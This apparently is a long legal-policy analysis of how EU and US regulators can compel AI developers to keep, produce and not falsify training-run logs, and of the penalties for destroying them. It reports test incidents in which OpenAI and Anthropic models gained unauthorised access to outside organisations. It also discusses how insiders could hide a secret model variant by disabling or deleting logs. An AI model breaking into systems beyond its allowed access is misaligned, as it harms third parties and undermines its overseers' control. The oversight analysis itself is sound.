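Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do this to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

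The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, details the access that the Commission can request for an evaluation. Under Article 2, this may include, beyond source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the evaluators use it. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". The provider must ensure that technical constraints don't materially impede the evaluation. The Commission must specify the means, conditions and deadline in a decision, and request only access appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

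Evaluators who had the public model's weights could confirm that it refuses dangerous requests, but they would learn nothing about the hidden variant, which is a different file. They would have to search the company's storage or read the scheduler's history to find it. Some employees can do both, so employee-level access could in principle be enough.

A company could object that Article 92 gives access to a model, and that the regulation adds only the infrastructure used to host it. The training cluster is often separate from the servers that answer users. The Commission could reply that, under its guidelines, a version fine-tuned by the original provider is still the same model, so a request for the model includes that version. This reply is fairly convincing for the fine-tuned version's weights, but less so for the job history of a whole training cluster.

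Outside experts must be independent, so before appointing one, the Commission considers any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. These checks exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, because the few firms with that expertise also test models for the developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin.

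### Why evaluators may have logging switched off

Under Article 2(3) of the regulation, the Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The provider's logs may therefore omit that access.

Evaluators have good reason to keep their prompts from the company they are testing. A company that could read the prompts would know what they were testing, and could train the model to do well on those tests or prepare its answers to questions that officials had not yet asked. Some test questions, such as those on biological weapons, are also dangerous, and every stored copy could leak.

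Turning off access logging during an evaluation leaves a gap in the provider's record. If logging were off for two weeks while evaluators used the same storage and machines as the company's staff, an insider who copied the weights or started a job then might leave no trace, and the gap would have a lawful explanation. If the weights later leaked, the company could blame the evaluators, who might be unable to prove they weren't responsible.

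The regulation does not require the Commission to log its own access in place of the provider, nor does it require a signed note of when logging stopped and resumed. Experts must maintain security protocols, which may well include some record of their sessions, but they decide whether to include one. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a narrower approach, such as having the evaluators work on an isolated copy of the model or having the company stop logging only the evaluators' accounts. The gap in the logs would then cover only the evaluation.

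### Signed submissions and live feeds

The regulation is stricter about documents from providers, who must submit them digitally with at least one qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The signature identifies the signer and shows whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received.

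A run log submitted in this way would be hard to alter afterwards, at least for as long as the Commission kept it. But the signature wouldn't show that the log was accurate when it was signed, because someone could have deleted entries before signing.

Article 14 also covers information that a provider shares in "real or near real-time" through an API. The Commission decides how and for how long the provider shares it, and may first invite the provider to suggest other methods. The clause does not set out when a company must supply such a live feed. But if the AI Office could justify requesting a live copy of the job history under Article 91, it would receive each entry before anyone had much time to change it.

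### Corrective measures and the right to be heard

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would do little about the hidden variant, because the insiders never put it on the market.

Under Article 93, Christoph explains, the Commission can also close a matter by making legally binding any commitments that the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue. A developer under investigation could offer to log every training run that starts from a released model and keep the logs for five years, presenting this as a way to reduce the risk of misuse by insiders. This might be the quickest route to a binding duty to keep run logs in Europe, since it needs no new legislation, but it would bind only the company that made the offer.

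In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures before it formally opens proceedings. The regulation requires an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission could keep a model off the market while it investigates. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the AI Act provides for the Commission to set the procedure for evaluations and fines but does not mention interim measures for models.

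Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. The regulation allows at least 21 days for a response before a fine. The provider can submit up to 50 pages of observations. Annexes of supporting evidence do not count towards that limit, so a provider could attach a run log of any length.

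The provider can also see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed, while a few named outside lawyers and experts may see the whole file. This is fair to a company facing a large fine, but it may worry an engineer who has secretly sent the AI Office a copy of the job history, since the company's lawyers might work out who had access to that history. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do more harm than good.

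### Can officials arrive unannounced or order a company to keep its records?

Competition inspectors can enter a company's offices without warning, copy its records, question staff, and seal a room or a cabinet overnight. The AI Act's articles on models do not mention these powers, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission similar ones over the largest platforms. A surprise visit leaves a company little time to edit its logs.

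The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, changed this in part. According to a summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amended Act lets the AI Office conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" for its tasks "under this Section". That last phrase limits the power considerably. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) places the new powers in Article 75, which concerns AI systems, whereas the powers over models are in a different section. The Commission's updated text of Article 92 also shows no changes from the Omnibus. So the AI Office can probably now inspect premises in connection with AI systems, but not models as such.

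The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. It has the same powers over these systems as national market surveillance authorities, including the power to carry out unannounced inspections. During negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* described a draft that gave inspectors access to companies' "premises, documents, employees and data".

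Officials could therefore visit a developer's European office to check whether its chatbot complied with the rules for AI systems, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. But they would struggle to explain why the check required the training history of a model no customer had ever used. If they found that history by accident, they might be able to open a separate inquiry, as competition inspectors can.

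Distance is a bigger obstacle, because most of the leading developers have their main offices outside the EU, where Commission inspectors cannot simply enter them. Inspectors can visit a European subsidiary, but it may not cooperate. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission inspected the online marketplace Temu in Ireland in December 2025 under its rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission has since provisionally concluded that Temu did not cooperate properly and failed to supply some of the requested information about its IT systems and business records.

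Regulators may be able to demand data stored abroad. In another foreign-subsidies case, in 2024, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend a demand that European subsidiaries of the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech supply staff emails held on servers in China. The ruling was interim and in a different field, but the AI Office would surely cite it if a Dublin subsidiary objected that the run logs were in California.

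The Commission also has no clear power to order a model provider to preserve its records. The Digital Services Act lets it require large platforms to retain documents, and in January 2026 it used this power to make X keep its internal documents about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year. The AI Act's equivalent, Article 89, allows the "necessary actions" to monitor compliance but does not mention retaining documents. A lawyer could argue that a preservation order is one such action, but legislators had spelled out the power in the Digital Services Act two years earlier and could easily have done so again. Interim measures are a possible substitute, but the test for them concerns damage to the public, which deleting a log rarely causes directly.

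The table compares the Commission's powers under these laws. "Systems" means AI systems under the AI Office's supervision since the Omnibus.

| Power | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems | Digital Services Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand documents from other companies, such as a cloud provider | No express power | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
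| Inspect premises | No express power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seal rooms or records during an inspection | No express power | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Order a company to retain documents | No express power | Unclear | Yes | No express power |

### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

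Article 91 of the AI Act says that the provider "shall supply" the information requested. Even so, the Commission seems to be following the more lenient procedure of competition law, under which a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after the second request.

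Most of the companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that these went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
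- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission did not send these questions to every advanced developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. The question about theft is the most closely related to run logs. A thorough answer would describe how the company records access to its weights, but that description would be compiled documentation, and the AI Office would still not have seen the log.

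The next round concerned incidents during tests that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

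By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

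The AI Office has to take some information on trust, such as the number of incidents. A company counts incidents by searching its own logs, and it decides which logs to search and what counts as an incident. The member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic about its review of test runs faced the same problem. To check such a number, the AI Office would need the underlying logs, or at least a sample it chose itself.

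As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It may open formal investigations that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could argue that both incidents happened during testing and that the Act excludes some research. The Commission could answer that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. If it wins that argument, it will have a stronger basis for asking about other internal activity, including training.

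The civil-society groups the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have asked for more than questionnaires in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute.

### Who reads the answers

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In the spring of 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of that unit had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The two reports may count slightly different groups, or some people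 may have left.

On either figure, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, and those people also evaluate models and follow up on incidents. Lawyers and copyright specialists elsewhere in the office presumably share the load. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

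Numbers like these affect what regulators can sensibly request. One official can read a 400-word description of a training process in a few minutes. A year of job history from a large cluster could contain hundreds of thousands of entries, many with names that only the team that chose them would understand. The AI Office would need software to search the history and someone who could recognize an unusual job. Without these, a short list of the jobs that started from a released model might be more useful.

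### What California and New York can compel

SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue developers but gives the office no special right to inspect them. The attorney general can use an older power in the state's Government Code, which lets department heads subpoena witnesses and documents while investigating possible violations of the law. Courts check only that the investigation is within the department's authority, the demand is reasonably definite, and the records are reasonably relevant. If a company refuses, the state has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

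The attorney general could use this power to obtain run logs if they were relevant to a duty in SB 53. For example, if a developer's published framework said that nobody could retrain a released model without approval from the safety team, the attorney general could subpoena the job history and the approvals to check whether the company had followed that rule. If the framework said nothing about retraining, it would be harder to show that the job history was relevant.

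The attorney general can also subpoena other companies, so California could ask a cloud provider for the bills and usage records that the European Commission cannot obtain under Article 91. That would help California look for a hidden training run, unless the developer owned its machines.

In New York, the attorney general or a new office in the Department of Financial Services could investigate developers. The attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in a business. A company might argue that one undisclosed training run is neither repeated nor persistent, but a series of false quarterly summaries probably would qualify. The new office will receive developers' filings from January 2027.

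The department usually has access to much more than filings. Its examiners can routinely inspect a bank's books, and its superintendent has a general power to subpoena records. But the legislature put the RAISE Act in the state's General Business Law, outside the banking and insurance laws that the department normally enforces, so a developer could dispute whether those powers apply to the Act. The office could ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena instead.

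### The right to object first

The US Constitution limits how quickly any of these officials can get a company's records. In the leading case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a city ordinance required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because it didn't let owners have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

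The required review can be modest. The police could issue a subpoena without showing probable cause, and the owner could then ask a judge to quash it. The Court expected most owners to comply. But a state law that fined an AI developer for failing to show an inspector its run logs on the spot would probably be invalid, because the developer would have no chance to seek review first.

Los Angeles argued that it needed surprise inspections because owners with time to prepare could falsify their registers. The Court replied that the police could still get a warrant without telling the owner, and that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. A scheduler's database is harder to guard than a book on a reception desk because it may have dozens of administrators in several cities. The nearest equivalent would be to copy the database at once and keep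 the copy sealed until the judge had ruled.

The rule has an exception for closely regulated industries, where businesses can expect inspections without warning. The Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development is unlikely to qualify, because no US state regulated it in this way before 2026.

*Patel* doesn't prevent a state from requiring a company to keep records. The hotel owners never challenged their duty to maintain the register, and the Court left that duty in place.

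## What happens to a developer that falsifies or destroys records?

A developer that gives the European Commission false information about its training can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. AI law usually imposes no penalty on a developer that never made a run log, or that deleted one before anybody asked for it. General laws on fraud and obstruction cover some of these cases, and in the United States they carry long prison terms, but prosecutors have to prove what the person who deleted the log intended.

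### Fines under the AI Act

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The same ceiling applies whether the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", refuses access for an evaluation, or disregards a corrective measure.

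Christoph gives a lower maximum for failures over information and access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Those numbers come from Article 99(5). In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that provision sets the fine for giving misleading answers to national authorities or to notified bodies (the organisations that certify high-risk products). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion under Article 101, compared with €500 million under Christoph's reading.

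Suppose the AI Office asks for a list of every job that started from the released weights, and the insiders from the earlier example delete the row for their own job before a colleague exports the table. The company could be fined for the incomplete answer if it was negligent, for instance because nobody compared the table with the files in storage, even if the lawyer who sent the answer believed it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to set up legal review and accuracy checks for such answers.

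If the company had deleted its whole job history months before the request, as the Act allows, and said so, its answer would be accurate and the Commission would probably have no grounds for a fine. Deleting the history after the request arrived would be different, because the company would then have failed to comply with it. Insiders who plan ahead therefore have a reason to keep no log rather than edit one.

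Fines must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. It has held the power only since August 2026, so nobody knows yet where in the range the fine for a false answer would fall. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", but it grants only the power to impose fines. The Commission therefore apparently can't make a company pay for each day it fails to respond, although it can in competition cases.

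Under its July 2026 regulation on procedure, the European Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. Any investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If insiders falsified a log in March 2027, the Commission would normally have until March 2032 to fine the company. A request in June 2030 would extend that deadline to June 2035, but further requests could not extend it past March 2037. A false answer to the 2030 request would be a new breach with its own five-year limit. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information.

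### State penalties, and one that is missing

California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry on the act, a large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework.

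The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* has the same list of violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* sets the same amounts and adds failure to have the annual audit to the list. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

Legislators had considered larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

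None of the lists includes the five-year duty to keep redacted text. A developer that destroyed that text after a year would violate SB 53 but face no penalty under the act. The attorney general could probably still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, but the maximum penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation. SB 53 also forbids all frontier developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large ones.

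None of the AI laws discussed here punishes a developer just for switching off a run log. A state could penalize the developer indirectly if its framework had promised continuous logging or if it later made a false statement about its controls. Under SB 53, it is unclear whether each unlogged run would then count as a separate violation. New York and Illinois charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in their disclosure statements, but those statements don't cover training.

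The state acts set no time limits for suing, so general rules apply. California normally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state, and New York allows three. A California attorney general who learned of a false statement two years after the company made it might be too late to sue, unless a court counted the year from the date of discovery.

### Federal crimes

Section 1519 of the federal criminal code is the main US law against falsifying records. It applies to anyone who knowingly "alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up, falsifies, or makes a false entry" in a record with intent to obstruct a federal matter (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, 2011). The maximum sentence is 20 years (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1519*).

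Congress wrote Section 1519 after employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The law firm Proskauer explains that courts had tied an older obstruction law closely to pending proceedings, and that prosecutors had to charge Andersen under a witness-tampering statute for telling others to shred documents. Section 1519 does not require a pending proceeding. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, requires only that the defendant intended to obstruct an actual or contemplated investigation. The defendant need not know that the investigation is federal, and obstruction need not be the main purpose.

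The attempt has to succeed. In a 2015 case that the instruction cites, the government failed to prove that a man who meant to delete some emails had done so, and moving them to a "deleted items" folder didn't count as concealment.

The section would readily cover an engineer who renamed the hidden job "evaluation test" to mislead federal investigators. It is a poor fit for an engineer who switched off the logger before starting the job, because no record ever existed to destroy or falsify. A prosecutor might argue that the gap conceals something in the surrounding log, but that would stretch the section's wording.

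The larger difficulty is that the matter must fall within the jurisdiction of a US department or agency, which excludes California's attorney general, New York's new office and the European Commission. Someone who deletes a log only to mislead the Commission probably doesn't violate section 1519. The matter would fall within federal jurisdiction if the FBI was investigating a related break-in, or if the developer had sold the model to a federal agency. Since President Trump revoked the 2023 order on reporting training runs, developers have had fewer routine dealings with federal officials about training.

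Prosecutors don't use the section often. TRAC's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* counts 12 prosecutions in the first half of fiscal year 2025, though that count may omit cases in which the section was a secondary charge.

Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a federal matter, or uses a document they know to be false, faces up to five years in prison. The same penalty applies to concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", although courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. The section does not apply to what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in a court case, according to LegalFix's *§ 1001. Statements or entries generally*. In Congress, it covers formal investigations, such as those by a committee. If a single member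 sent a developer a letter, such as the one Anthropic received about its test runs, a false reply would probably not be covered.

An older New York law comes closer than any of these to a ban on switching off a log. Under the state's penal law, a person commits a crime if, with intent to defraud, they make a false entry in a company's business records, delete a true entry, or prevent someone from making a true entry. Business records include computer data. The offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony with up to four years in prison if the person also meant to commit or conceal another crime. The law would fit the hidden run well if the insiders disabled the scheduler's accounting to deceive someone. However, the conduct needs a connection to New York, and the prosecutor has to show intent to defraud, which is more than a wish for privacy.

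### What changes when a developer's shares are traded

Listing on a US stock exchange creates much of the federal connection that is otherwise missing, because the company then files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have done for years. A false statement in such a filing can violate section 1001, and destroying records to obstruct an SEC inquiry can violate section 1519.

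Listed companies must also keep books and records that accurately reflect their transactions and assets "in reasonable detail", and no one may knowingly falsify them. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial reports, and face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully make a false certification.

These duties cover compute bills more clearly than run logs, because an invoice for 70 GPU-days records a transaction and the name of the job that used them mostly does not. A court might also resist a broad reading. In 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's attempt to treat poor cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds as a failure of internal accounting controls, because Congress had meant financial accounting. The SEC would face the same objection if it called a missing scheduler entry an accounting failure. It would do better to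 show that the developer had misled investors, for instance by falsely telling them that nobody could retrain its models without approval.

### Lost evidence in civil cases

Companies also have to preserve evidence for lawsuits. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules governs lost electronic evidence. The rule, quoted in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve information it should have kept for current or expected litigation, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm.

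Harsher sanctions require that the party specifically intended to deprive its opponent of the lost material. Only then can a judge tell the jury to assume the material was unfavourable, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default (Allman, 2024). Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as sufficient for that jury instruction, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015).

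The intent requirement limited the sanctions in *Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019). An employee of One DC, one of the plaintiffs, had deleted relevant data after the suit began, and the defendants asked the federal court in Washington to dismiss the organisation from the case. The judge found no intent to deprive the defendants of the data, and so refused to dismiss One DC and awarded only some fees and costs.

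A developer therefore faces the least legal risk if it deletes a run log before anyone threatens to sue, under an ordinary schedule for deleting old files. If the log is lost later, the developer can often keep the sanction small by plausibly blaming an automatic clean-up. The rule punishes bad faith reasonably well, but proving bad faith usually requires other records.

### The copyright suits against OpenAI

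Lawsuits by newspapers and authors against OpenAI have tested these rules on an AI developer's records. In the best-known order, issued on 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These logs recorded what ChatGPT produced and were not run logs. The newspapers worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around their paywalls would delete those conversations, destroying evidence of copying.

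OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The company objected that the order forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people uninvolved in the case and conflicted with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order never covered the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts ruled out storage.

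The duty to preserve conversations conflicted only in part with the GDPR, which lets people demand erasure of their data but makes an exception for data that a company needs to establish or defend legal claims. The difficulty was proportionality, since most of the conversations had no bearing on any claim. The parties agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, and the judge approved this in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the newspapers had identified. The parties then disputed access to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

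Run logs raise much less of a privacy problem because they contain the usernames of a few hundred or thousand employees rather than strangers' medical worries. A law requiring developers to keep the logs would also give them a legal basis for keeping those names. Training datasets are harder because they can contain personal information about almost anyone. A company asked to keep every dataset for ten years could fairly object on privacy grounds, but that objection would be weak if it only had to keep a list of filenames and hashes.

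The authors' suits did involve training material. In 2022, before the first of the authors sued, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books taken from Library Genesis, a pirate library. It first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, and later argued that its reasons were protected by lawyer-client privilege. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal.

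Rule 37(e) would be hard for the authors to use, since they would have to show that OpenAI already anticipated litigation in 2022. The reason for the deletion still matters, because wilful infringement can raise statutory damages to $150,000 per work, and an attempt to hide the source would suggest that OpenAI knew it had a legal problem. Deletion can also leave traces elsewhere, as it did here in colleagues' messages.

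A smaller incident in 2024 shows a risk of inspecting records on a developer's own machines. The newspapers' experts were searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided when OpenAI engineers erased some of the experts' results. Most of the files could be recovered, but without the names and folders that made them useful. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

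### Who is liable

The AI laws punish companies. Fines under Article 101 fall on the provider, and the state penalties fall on the large frontier developer, so an insider who falsified a log would pay nothing under any of these laws. Shareholders would bear the cost, including those who knew nothing about the falsification.

Criminal law, by contrast, can punish the engineer who changed the entry and the executive who ordered the change. A US company is also criminally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If executives ran the hidden variant for their own purposes, the company could argue that it was their victim.

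| Law | Conduct | Maximum | Who is liable | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breach of the Act; incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Provider | 5 years; 10 with restarts |
| California SB 53 | False statements, missing documents or incident reports, breach of own framework | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developer | 1 year |
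| New York RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Large frontier developer | 3 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, and a missing audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Large frontier developer | Unclear |
| Section 1519 | Falsifying or destroying a record to obstruct a federal matter | 20 years in prison | Individuals; companies pay fines | 5 years |
| Section 1001 | Lying in a federal matter | 5 years in prison, in most cases | Individuals; companies pay fines | 5 years |
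| New York penal law | False, deleted or prevented entries, with intent to defraud | 4 years in prison | Individuals; companies pay fines | 2 years, or 5 for a felony |

### How anyone would find out

Officials who see only what a company sends them are unlikely to notice that a training run is missing from its records. An employee is more likely to report it, and SB 53 protects some employees who do. AGORA's text of the bill limits the special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but a system administrator who notices a two-hour gap in the scheduler's history might not. Legislators removed contractors from the bill.

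California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. But switching off a run log isn't a violation in itself, so the administrator would have to connect the missing log to a broken promise in the framework or to a false statement. Covered employees may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

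SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those to journalists, outside evaluators or foreign regulators. A covered employee dismissed over a protected report has a fairly strong case, because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have happened anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses.

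Illinois copied most of this but left out the rule on the burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as Morrison Foerster points out, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, has also covered such reports. The directive works through member states' national laws, so it should protect an engineer in Dublin or Paris. It probably wouldn't protect an engineer in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office, and neither would SB 53, because the office isn't on its list of recipients for protected reports.

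A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why the choice of recipient matters. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave no further details.

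The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. Their letter to the company's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals will discourage open disagreement.

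It is unclear from the public facts who is right, and neither account involves falsified records. If Korbak's account is correct, SB 53's special protection would probably not have covered what he told METR, because the law does not list private evaluators among the recipients. That protection would probably also not cover an employee who showed an evaluator a gap in a run log.

### What a penalty costs in expectation

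A simple way to compare these penalties is by their expected cost, p × F, where F is the penalty and p is the probability that the developer is caught and punished. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion falsifies an answer about its training and has a 5% chance of being caught.

Under Article 101, the highest fine is 3% of €50 billion, or €1.5 billion. The expected cost is:

0.05 × €1.5 billion = €75 million

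For one violation of SB 53 it is:

0.05 × $1 million = $50,000

Even at New York's $3 million for a repeated violation, the result is $150,000. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* quotes Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul as saying at the signing of SB 315 that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". If hiding a run were worth €100 million to the company, the maximum EU fine would outweigh the benefit once the chance of punishment exceeded 6.7%, while a single $1 million penalty would not outweigh it even if detection were certain.

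The 5% is invented. It would result from, for example, a 10% chance that someone reports the run and a 50% chance that officials can then prove negligence or intent within the time limit. The calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, the expected cost would fall to €7.5 million.

Other omissions make the formula understate the deterrent. A developer caught lying could lose customers, face investor lawsuits, or have to withdraw its model, any of which might cost more than the fine. Several false quarterly summaries could also count as several violations. The formula also treats the company as one person, but the insiders who benefit from the variant would not pay the company's fine and might go to prison. For an executive, a 1% chance of several years in prison could matter more than a 5% chance that the company loses €1.5 billion.

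The probability of detecting a breach depends partly on the developer's records. Suppose the fine for a breach is €1.5 billion, and the run log would give officials a 5% chance of proving one. If deleting the log reduces that chance to 1%, the expected fine falls from €75 million to €15 million, so the deletion is worth €60 million to the company. A higher fine for the breach would make the deletion worth even more, unless the law also punished the deletion.

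## Have record-keeping laws in other industries prevented falsification?

Record-keeping laws have made some older industries more honest, but they did not stop falsification altogether in any of the four described here. Researchers have measured the laws' effects in truck driving and factory pollution. For stockbrokers and drug makers, the evidence comes from fines and inspection reports, which show how records fail but not how often. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI developers' run logs.

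### Truck drivers' hours

An American truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours a day, within a 14-hour window, a limit meant to keep tired drivers off the road. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of US bus and large-truck crashes involve fatigue. For decades drivers wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which some called comic books because they were so easy to falsify.

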